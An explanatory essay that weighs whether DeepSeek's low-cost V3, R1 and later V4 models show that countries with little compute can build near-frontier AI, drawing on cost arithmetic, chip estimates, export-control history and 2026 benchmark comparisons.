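# Does DeepSeek prove that countries with little compute can build near-frontier AI?

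## December 2024 to February 2025: a cheap model and the hopes it raised

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 26 December 2024 it released a general-purpose model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both scored close to the best American models on many tests. DeepSeek said the computing used to train V3 cost under $6 million. By comparison, Quartz noted at the time, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

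The gap between those two sums started an argument about which countries can build advanced AI. Many people had assumed that only the United States and China could supply enough compute, the processing power used to develop and run AI models. That left little room for the middle powers, countries other than those two with real economic and technical weight. But if a little-known Chinese firm working under American restrictions could get close to the frontier, the most capable models available at a given date, then perhaps a firm in France or India could too.

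### Why more compute usually gives a better model

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. More parameters let the model capture finer patterns, and more text supplies more patterns to capture, but both require more calculations. Researchers have found that the error falls in a regular way, known as a scaling law, as models, text and compute grow together. Each further gain of the same size takes several times more compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the second model, starts from the same premise. It says that reasoning ability can emerge in sufficiently large models, but that achieving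 it through scale typically takes a great deal of computing.

A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves with compute under a given set of methods. Better methods get more performance from the same compute, so a lab with few chips can match what a richer lab achieved with many a year earlier. DeepSeek did something like this.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek set out the sum in the technical report that came with V3. It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, to comply with export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The chip calculates as fast as the H100 that American labs were using but exchanges data with its neighbours more slowly. Each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 chip-hours, about 3.7 days on the whole cluster, and there were 14.8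 trillion tokens:

14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million chip-hours

Later stages, in which DeepSeek extended the length of text the model could handle and taught it to respond to users, raised the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 for each chip-hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

Since the company ran the job on its own cluster, the $2 is a notional rent.

The reported chip-hours are believable. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token for every parameter in use, two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute the corrections. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second on each chip, or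 about a third of the chip's rated maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs commonly reach that rate. Anyone who downloads the model can check the parameter count, but the token count is DeepSeek's own claim.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.576 million covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, although much of the coverage conflated the two models. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an early analysis by the researcher Nathan Lambert, treated the chip-hours as a good measure of efficiency but called it deceptive to use them to price the model.

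### Where the savings came from

Measured by chip-hours, DeepSeek's V3 was strikingly efficient to train. Meta's Llama 3 405B, the strongest open model of mid-2024, took 30.8 million chip-hours, according to Interconnects, or eleven times as many as V3.

Most of that gap comes from one design choice. Llama 3 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its 671 billion parameters sit in separate blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Only 37 billion parameters, the active parameters, are used for each token. Llama 3 405B therefore uses about eleven times as many parameters per token as V3, which is also about the size of the gap. Meta trained on a similar amount of text, so the chips in the two runs did about the same amount of useful calculation per hour, and DeepSeek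 needed fewer hours because its model needed fewer calculations per token.

Getting that pace from the restricted chips was itself an achievement. DeepSeek wrote its own software for moving data between chips, to make up for the H800's slower links. It also did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, where most labs used 16 bits for each number. Shorter numbers take half the memory and let the chip calculate faster, but they are rounded more coarsely. The engineers therefore kept the more delicate steps at higher precision, and because of those steps Interconnects put the gain at somewhat less than a doubling.

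DeepSeek also reduced the memory its models need. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results (keys and values) for all the text so far, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. With long texts, this store becomes a bottleneck. Earlier methods shrank it by using fewer separate sets of keys and values, but lost some quality, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. The review reports that MLA needs a far smaller store and performs better than the standard design. This mainly makes a model cheaper to run, but it also matters for training when the training consists of having the model generate text.

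R1's training was of that sort. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program adjusts it towards the ones that earn a reward. The questions came from fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer against a known result or run the code on test cases. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The program scored them and compared each score r with the rest of its group:

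advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The right answers then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the program makes the reasoning behind the right ones more likely. The group average replaces the second network that the usual method trains to judge how well the model is doing, and nobody has to write out worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained in this way alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. R1-Zero must have written some five million answers over the whole run, so generating each one efficiently saves a lot of compute.

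The method has two limits for anyone hoping to copy it. It works best where a machine can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero as weak in writing and open-ended questions, and prone to mixing Chinese with English. DeepSeek added several thousand example conversations and more rounds of training to produce R1. The method also has to start from a strong model, which DeepSeek had in V3.

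### Who drew which lesson

Investors reacted first. On Monday 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chips sold. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. By the same logic, cheaper AI would raise the demand for chips. The sell-off is evidence of little except what investors feared, but Nadella's argument suggests a disadvantage for countries with few chips. If better methods make every chip more productive, whoever owns the most chips gains the most. DeepSeek had published its methods, and the United States Studies Centre, a research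 institute in Sydney, expected American laboratories to adopt many of them within weeks.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on 25 January that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", in a post that Yicai Global's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek's open source LLM gets high praise* reported. In a longer version, which Capacity Media's *Meta's AI chief* printed, he rejected the idea that China was overtaking the United States and said that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and from Meta's own Llama models. LeCun had an interest in promoting open models, since Meta had built its AI strategy on giving them away. "Surpassing" was also an overstatement, because R1 had roughly drawn level with OpenAI's o1. Still, the release of V3 and R1 changed the position of other countries. Both are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so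 a government could put a model close to the best American ones on its own servers. It could use and adapt that model, but would still be some way short of being able to build the next one.

At a press conference on 30 January, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek on Indian servers and also build its own models to compete with the best in the world. At least six developers could build such models in eight to ten months "on the outer limit", or four to six on an optimistic estimate, according to *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months* (Aryan, 2025). In Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race*, Vaishnaw said that "algorithmic efficiency matters a lot" because it could deliver a model at lower cost and in less time than any so far.

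Vaishnaw's other argument, about chips, was weaker. The government had lined up 18,693 chips for a shared national facility. In the official release, Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the ministry called this about nine times what DeepSeek had. But that compares India's total with the roughly 2,000 chips DeepSeek used for one training run, not with all the chips it owned. Those 2,000 also worked as one cluster on one job, whereas India's were to come from ten suppliers, with about 10,000 ready at that point, and serve start-ups, researchers and students across the country. The ministry's case on cost was stronger. At its subsidised rate of under 100 rupees an hour, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost less than 280 million rupees, about 0.3% of the budget of India's national AI programme. If the final training run were the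 only expense, dozens of governments could have paid for one.

In France, the news came after President Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure, on 21 January. People in Paris had concluded that they could never raise such sums, and DeepSeek revived the hope that spending would not decide everything. Justin Vaïsse, whose Paris Peace Forum was helping to organise an international AI summit there, said that first someone storms the fortress and then someone else enters by a back door. "It's just a shame it wasn't the Europeans who found that back door," he told Politico, in an article that Kritik Bakış reproduced as *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025). A French official involved in the summit was more hopeful, telling The Irish Times in *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race intensifies* (2025) that some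 players wanted everyone to believe that it was "game over", and that the news from China showed otherwise.

The leaders were less consistent. Days before the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said in a CNN interview, "We are not in the race today," as Egypt Independent reported. He then announced €109 billion of investment in France, much of it for data centres, and at the summit he declared the European Union back in the race. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the race "far from over" and said she wanted developers to compete on how innovative they were, "not just on their access to chips". She did not mention DeepSeek, and she promised "gigafactories" for training very large models and a plan to mobilise €200 billion. European governments used DeepSeek as a sign that latecomers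 had a chance, but they still acted as if latecomers needed compute.

Mistral, the Paris company that Macron likes to present as Europe's answer to OpenAI, had the most at stake. It called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" (The Jordan Times, *France's Mistral hails DeepSeek's AI model*, 2025). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Reuters reporter Florence Loeve that DeepSeek had benefited from technology Mistral shared in 2023 (probably its mixture-of-experts model) and that Mistral would now benefit in turn. Others in French technology wondered whether DeepSeek had vindicated Mistral's cheap and open approach or put the company out of business. Both were possible, because a published method helps every follower and so gives none of them an edge over the others.

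Commentators drew the widest conclusions. David Kirichenko, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, argued that second movers can replicate pioneers' work at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost, and that a European start-up could prove just as innovative as DeepSeek. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* went further and predicted that "more small players and middle powers" would enter the field using DeepSeek's training strategies, because algorithmic innovation can overcome scaling laws. V3 is not evidence that it can. DeepSeek got more out of its compute, but it still used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and nothing in its results suggests that ten times as many would not have produced a better model. Kirichenko's argument also depends on there being pioneers whose work second movers can replicate.

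The United States Studies Centre was less optimistic. It said that DeepSeek's claims, true or not, had created a worldwide impression that the barriers to entry were lower than people had thought, and that this had already prompted calls in India for home-built models. But it thought Australia and similar countries were unlikely to produce the world's most capable models, and advised them to back companies that build products on other developers' models. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) noted the hope that Europe "could finally catch up" but said it was "not that straightforward".

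### Three claims in one

People disagree partly because they conflate three claims: that a country can train a good model cheaply, that it can come near the frontier, and that it can stay there. DeepSeek's releases provide different amounts of evidence on each claim, and each requires a separate inference from one Chinese laboratory to a whole country.

V3 is good evidence that a skilled team can train a strong model with a few million dollars' worth of chip time, once it knows what to run. To do the same, a country needs a few thousand well-connected chips and engineers who can make DeepSeek's methods work. The methods were public, but such engineers were harder to find. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well, and expected the total cost of a model of V3's quality to fall to about $5.5 million only "in a few years".

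To count as near-frontier, a model must match, across a broad range of tests, what the best models could do up to about a year earlier. R1 reached that level in mathematics, programming and reasoning within months of o1. Whether this is evidence that compute-poor countries (those with a tenth or less of the leading laboratories' compute) could do the same depends on how limited DeepSeek's resources were. If it relied on many more chips than the 2,048 in its report, on unusual talent, or on the outputs of American models, a country would need substitutes for those too.

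DeepSeek's two releases, less than four weeks apart, could not show whether a country with little compute can stay near the frontier. The frontier moves, so a country that wants to keep up has to pay repeatedly for new experiments and new models, while competing with richer rivals who have read the same papers. The Diplomat's article argued that no laboratory can hold a lasting technological advantage, which, if true, applies to newcomers too. Liang himself acknowledged, according to Quartz, that the lack of high-end chips was still a bottleneck for DeepSeek.

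## 2025: what the low figure left out

The better-informed sceptics of 2025 accepted the $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, even called the stated chip-hours "if anything high" for a model of that design in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* The dispute was about what a laboratory must already have before it can make such a run. DeepSeek could own more chips than almost any other company in China and still be short of them.

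### The chips behind the run

High-Flyer began buying chips to trade shares. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from a Washington think tank, reports that the fund had 100 chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, when the A100 was the most advanced AI chip in the world. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many at the time. The fund had also spent about $180 million on two data centres.

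High-Flyer acknowledged the A100s, but how much it added later is much less certain. The most widely quoted figure came from one consulting firm, SemiAnalysis. Its *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 31 January 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. About 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. The rest were H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and some of those were still on order. The report estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost another $944 million.

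According to CSIS, the estimate rested on anonymous industry sources. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a long interview with Liang Wenfeng, described the 50,000 figure as Patel's "best guess". CSIS and others repeated the number, which made it look better supported than it was. DeepSeek disclosed only the chips it used for particular runs. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. DeepSeek probably trained V3 on H800s, because much of the model's engineering makes sense only for chips with slow links, but that doesn't show what other chips the company owned.

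Even if the estimate is right, 50,000 overstates DeepSeek's capacity for training. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by two researchers at the American policy institute, puts the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times below the H100's. With 30,000 H20s, the CSIS breakdown of the estimate, the fleet was worth

20,000 + 30,000 / 6.7 ≈ 24,500 H100s

RAND said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge chips. DeepSeek therefore had perhaps a tenth of a leading lab's compute, or a quarter if the lab had only 100,000 chips. That is close to the threshold for compute-poor, but DeepSeek still had far more than the 2,048 chips in its report.

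The surplus mattered because research consumes most of a laboratory's computing. Twenty thousand H100s and H800s supply about 175 million chip-hours in a year, and training V3 took 2.8 million, or 1.6% of that. DeepSeek could use much of the remainder for trial runs, although trading and serving users took a share. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving method in V3. The $1.6 billion covers several years of computing for both a laboratory and a hedge fund, so it is closer to the cost of running a company that can produce a model like V3 than to the cost of V3 itself.

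### R1 for $294,000

In September 2025 DeepSeek published an even smaller number. *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with a supplement that gave the cost of training as $294,000. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks this down into 147,000 chip-hours at the same notional $2 an hour. The experimental R1-Zero ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 itself ran on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. Creating example answers took another 5,000.

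All of this work built on V3, so the two models together cost about $5.9 million in chip time. DeepSeek gave no figure for salaries or for the preparatory experiments, which it ran on a smaller model using A100s. The company acknowledged owning A100s for the first time when it mentioned those experiments.

If the disclosed figure is accurate, it also settled a disagreement from January. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because the amount would reveal how many chips it had. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had correctly guessed that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make from V3. He reasoned that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make a good reasoning model at once, but only until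 the leaders scaled the method up. A government would have been wrong to treat $294,000 as the lasting price of a reasoning model.

### The people

The $5.6 million also excludes DeepSeek's payroll. Patel and colleagues put the staff at about 150 and repeated a claim that promising candidates could earn over $1.3 million. Even at a tenth of that salary, 150 people would cost about $20 million a year, more than three times the cost of the V3 run.

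Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the backgrounds of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. They found records for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had studied or worked in the United States at some time, 31 of them for only a year. Thirty-one researchers had worked on all five papers, and Zegart and Johnston treated them as the company's core.

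Liang had told an interviewer in July 2024 that there were "no wizards" at DeepSeek, mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. Zegart and Johnston replied that the team was "not so green after all". The median citation count was 501 for DeepSeek's core group, its most committed researchers, against 338 for everyone listed on OpenAI's o1 report. When all DeepSeek authors are included, their median falls to 249.

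The database also seems to confuse people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston list Liang among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to the interview his background is entirely local. They also give DeepSeek authors current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Such errors would exaggerate the team's foreign ties, so the purely Chinese share may well be higher than 55%. Citation counts are also partly a result of success. When Zegart and Johnston repeated the analysis for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, with 356 authors on seven papers, the median citation count had risen to 681, partly because other researchers had taken up DeepSeek's own work. The share with purely Chinese careers had barely changed, at 53.5%.

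V3 took both skilled engineers and economical use of compute, but the need to economize doesn't explain why DeepSeek was the one to build it, because every Chinese lab faced the same American restrictions. According to the interviewer, most of them copied the design of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had engineers from a trading business in which firms compete to cut billionths of a second from a transaction. Leading American labs told CSIS that they recruit from that industry too. DeepSeek's chips also helped it attract engineers. Its job advertisements promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips, and Liang said that anyone with an idea could start using the training cluster without approval. A country that wants to repeat this needs such engineers and enough spare compute for experiments that fail.

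### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei's late January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, made the most influential case against reading V3 as a breakthrough. He accepted the $5.6 million figure and argued that it was about what one should have expected.

Amodei illustrates the scaling laws with a model that costs $1 million to train and might solve 20% of important coding tasks, while a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware reduce the cost of reaching any given level each year, and he guesses the reduction is about fourfold. Companies put the savings into training better models, spending as much as before or more, because a more intelligent model is worth so much more to them.

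He then compared V3 with this curve. Anthropic had trained its Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost of an equally good model to a quarter. V3 was somewhat worse, and Amodei counted that as another factor of two, so a model like it should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, which fits "a few $10M's". Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best" and that the real news was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

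Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and raises billions of dollars from investors who have to believe that the best models will keep requiring that much money. He had also called for stricter export controls before R1 came out. Two of the numbers his argument depends on, Sonnet's cost and the factor of two, come from him, and outsiders cannot check them.

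The fourfold rate has better support. RAND estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and that hardware doubles its performance per dollar every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Together these give a factor of about four. But DeepSeek's H800s belonged to the same generation as the American laboratories' H100s, so DeepSeek probably got little of the hardware gain. Without that gain, the expected saving is less than sixfold, and V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $32 million. It is still fair to call V3 "roughly on trend", but not to add "at best".

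Another reply is that a trend is made up of improvements that people have to find, and Patel and colleagues credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability. They also noted, in support of Amodei, that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 and received none of the attention that R1 did.

Amodei had weaker support for his claim that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American companies. He put the gap in chips at two- to threefold, but that figure counts an H20 as equal to an H100.

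For countries with little compute, an ordinary trend is in one way better news than a breakthrough. If the price of a given model falls fourfold every year, a government can wait until it can afford one, even if there is never another DeepSeek.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

A country that waits reaches the performance the leaders used to have. Pilz, Heim and Brown worked this out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), more than a year before V3. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute, and this function improves every year as chips and algorithms improve. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the richest developers.

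Suppose one laboratory has ten times the compute of another, both use the same methods, and efficiency rises fourfold a year. Efficiency then takes about 20 months to rise tenfold. The table measures compute by what it could achieve with today's methods, and its scores come from Amodei's illustration.

| | Smaller laboratory | Larger laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 units, 40% of tasks | 100 units, 60% of tasks |
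| 20 months later | 100 units, 60% of tasks | 1,000 units, 80% of tasks |

The smaller laboratory reaches 60% without buying any chips, but it is still 20 months behind. At this rate, a developer stays within a year of the frontier only if the leaders have at most four times its compute. Amodei thought V3 was 7 to 10 months behind the American models, less than DeepSeek's shortage of chips would suggest. DeepSeek's skill may explain the shorter delay. American companies also may not yet have finished a model trained with all their new chips.

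A newcomer is unlikely to start with the same methods. In the July 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the compute of the best in the world because its model designs and training were weaker, and that this doubled again because it learned less from its data. If a newcomer needs four times the compute, the tenfold gap in the example becomes fortyfold and the delay grows from 20 months to 32. DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps in methods, and V3 suggests that it had largely done so within five months. Because DeepSeek published its methods, others could catch up faster.

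Leading developers could also read the published research, and they publish less of their own. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Large developers have also doubled their spending on training about every two years. If a larger laboratory does this while a smaller one keeps its spending constant, a tenfold gap between them becomes twentyfold after two years. The smaller laboratory then needs another 26 months to reach the level its rival has at that point.

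Smaller labs can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a more accurate one would bring little benefit. A government that wants a model for this kind of task doesn't need to keep up with the frontier, but the ambition DeepSeek inspired was to build near-frontier AI with little compute.

### Had the export controls failed?

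In the 2024 interview, Liang said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

Many people nevertheless concluded from DeepSeek's success that the ban had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued two days after Nvidia's fall that engineers who cannot get more chips learn to do more with the ones they have, while their American counterparts feel less pressure to. The Chinese government, which would like Washington to think the controls useless, welcomed this argument, as did the Chinese press. Global Times' *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025), an editorial in a state-run newspaper, credited "sanctions driving innovation" and added that other countries could emulate DeepSeek. In March the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters,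 "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," according to GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions*.

The argument that scarcity helped DeepSeek has some merit, since the controls caused the slow links that its engineers worked around. But scarcity also reduces the number of experiments a laboratory can run, as RAND objected, and American companies work on efficiency too. RAND also argued that start-ups with little compute would lead the field if scarcity really helped, but this is less convincing in DeepSeek's case.

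The stronger objection is that Chinese companies could legally buy almost all the chips they wanted until October 2023. High-Flyer bought its A100s before there were any controls. The rules of October 2022 then restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that stayed under one limit. Instead, CSIS reports, Nvidia blew tiny fuses built into finished A100s, which slowed the links but left the processing power intact, and made the H800 with only minor changes to the H100. Former officials told CSIS that the US government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two modified chips until October 2023.

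So V3 shows what a good team could do under export controls that did not yet restrict much. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, reaches the same judgement. If the H20 had been the only chip available, the V3 run would have taken 2,048 chips about 380 days instead of 57, based on RAND's ratio. The actual slowdown would probably have been smaller, because the H20 has faster memory and DeepSeek could have used more chips at once. Relying on the H20 would still have made each experiment slower or more expensive.

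"Not yet" can be used to defend any policy, but Amodei made the defence testable by predicting that the gap in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. The controls could also fail for reasons unrelated to ingenuity. RAND itself listed smuggling, stockpiles of memory chips, and the hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Huawei, China's main chip designer, in breach of the rules. CSIS thought controls could at best slow China down.

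The *Global Times* was too quick to offer DeepSeek as a model for other countries. Many of them are short of chips, and the shortage alone has not made their engineers inventive. High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s and staff who knew how to run them before DeepSeek existed.

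## 2026: how DeepSeek fared against the frontier

DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new design since V3, on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after V3. V4 came in two sizes, both open-weight. V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September, with an update on 17 October. By then American laboratories had had more than a year to absorb DeepSeek's methods and install new chips, so the 2026 models are the first real evidence on whether DeepSeek could stay near the frontier.

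### V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek described both sizes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and learned from 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and learned from 32 trillion. The rule of thumb that gave 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 gives:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

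V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24

V4-Flash took about a quarter less computation to train than V3, but in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a later refinement of V3, on most benchmarks. The computation needed to reach a given quality was still falling. V4-Pro took three times as much computation as V3. At V3's training speed and assumed chip rental price, that would cost about $16 million. Unlike with V3, DeepSeek did not publish its own cost estimate.

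Much of the redesign was for long texts, which require the model to store more keys and values and do more computation to use them. V4 reduces both by merging neighbouring entries. Some layers then attend only to the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more entries into each one and attend to all the results. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 does, and a tenth of the storage for keys and values.

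DeepSeek made V4.1-Flash even cheaper to run (DeepSeek, 2026). The model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the company said V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro and sent all V4-Pro requests to it from 14 September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens. V4-Pro had cost $3.48 in April.

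### Three months behind, or eighteen?

DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag is the smallest. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models, but this summarizes only its results on reasoning tests, where it fell just short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper acknowledges that V4-Pro also trailed on knowledge tests and on tasks for agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own.

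In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assessed the model. Two of them cited an earlier estimate that the United States leads China as a whole by about seven months. They judged V4 to be consistent with that estimate but did not test the model themselves.

The US government did. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

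chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into the probability that the model solves the task, which is one half when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about twelve times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

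| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Both models score close to full marks on the first two tests, so those tests can't show much difference between them. The wide gaps are on the last three, for which DeepSeek had not reported scores. PortBench is private and the puzzle set is nearly private, which makes it hard for a developer to tune a model to them. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These steps reduce the concern that a US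 agency might favor American models. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind is the best available figure for April. In January 2025, Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind, so the gap had stayed about the same.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a composite score, the Intelligence Index, which can't be converted into months behind the frontier. At the end of July, an updated V4-Flash scored 50, ten points more than the April version with the same architecture and six more than V4-Pro. An August update raised V4-Pro to 53, according to a comparison in Willison (2026), but *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* still placed it roughly 10 points below the best closed models. DeepSeek was not clearly first in China either. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that a model from the phone maker Xiaomi led the open-weight models on the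 index in October, but they also found that V4.1-Flash offered the best performance for its price on a software engineering test.

The largest estimate comes from Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in DeepSeek's first funding round that the company was 12 to 18 months behind. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) describes minutes of the meeting. Several accounts of it leaked in July, and DeepSeek has confirmed none of them. Liang may have been comparing companies rather than released models, since American laboratories have usually started on their next model by the time they release one. He was also asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the gap, just as DeepSeek's researchers had a reason to play it down. A model eight months behind still counts as near-frontier, but 18 months is too far behind to qualify.

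### A twentieth of the compute

According to the same minutes, DeepSeek had reached its results with about a twentieth of the compute used by the leading American companies. It owned the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800, and had received most of them in the previous two months.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips, equivalent to about 24,500 H100s in computing performance. If most of the 20,000 had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before that. Either the estimate was far too high, or many of those chips belonged to High-Flyer or never arrived, or Liang left some out of his count. Even 10,000 chips would supply more than 30 times V3's chip-hours in a year, so the larger point about V3 still holds.

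With a twentieth of the leaders' compute, DeepSeek should be further behind than it is. If both sides used the same methods and efficiency rose fourfold a year, a twentyfold compute gap would put DeepSeek about 26 months behind. To be only eight months behind, it would have to get about eight times as much out of its compute as the leaders do. To be 12 to 18 months behind, it would need two and a half to five times as much. These are rough estimates of the efficiency advantage DeepSeek would need, because the leaders also spend much of their compute on serving customers.

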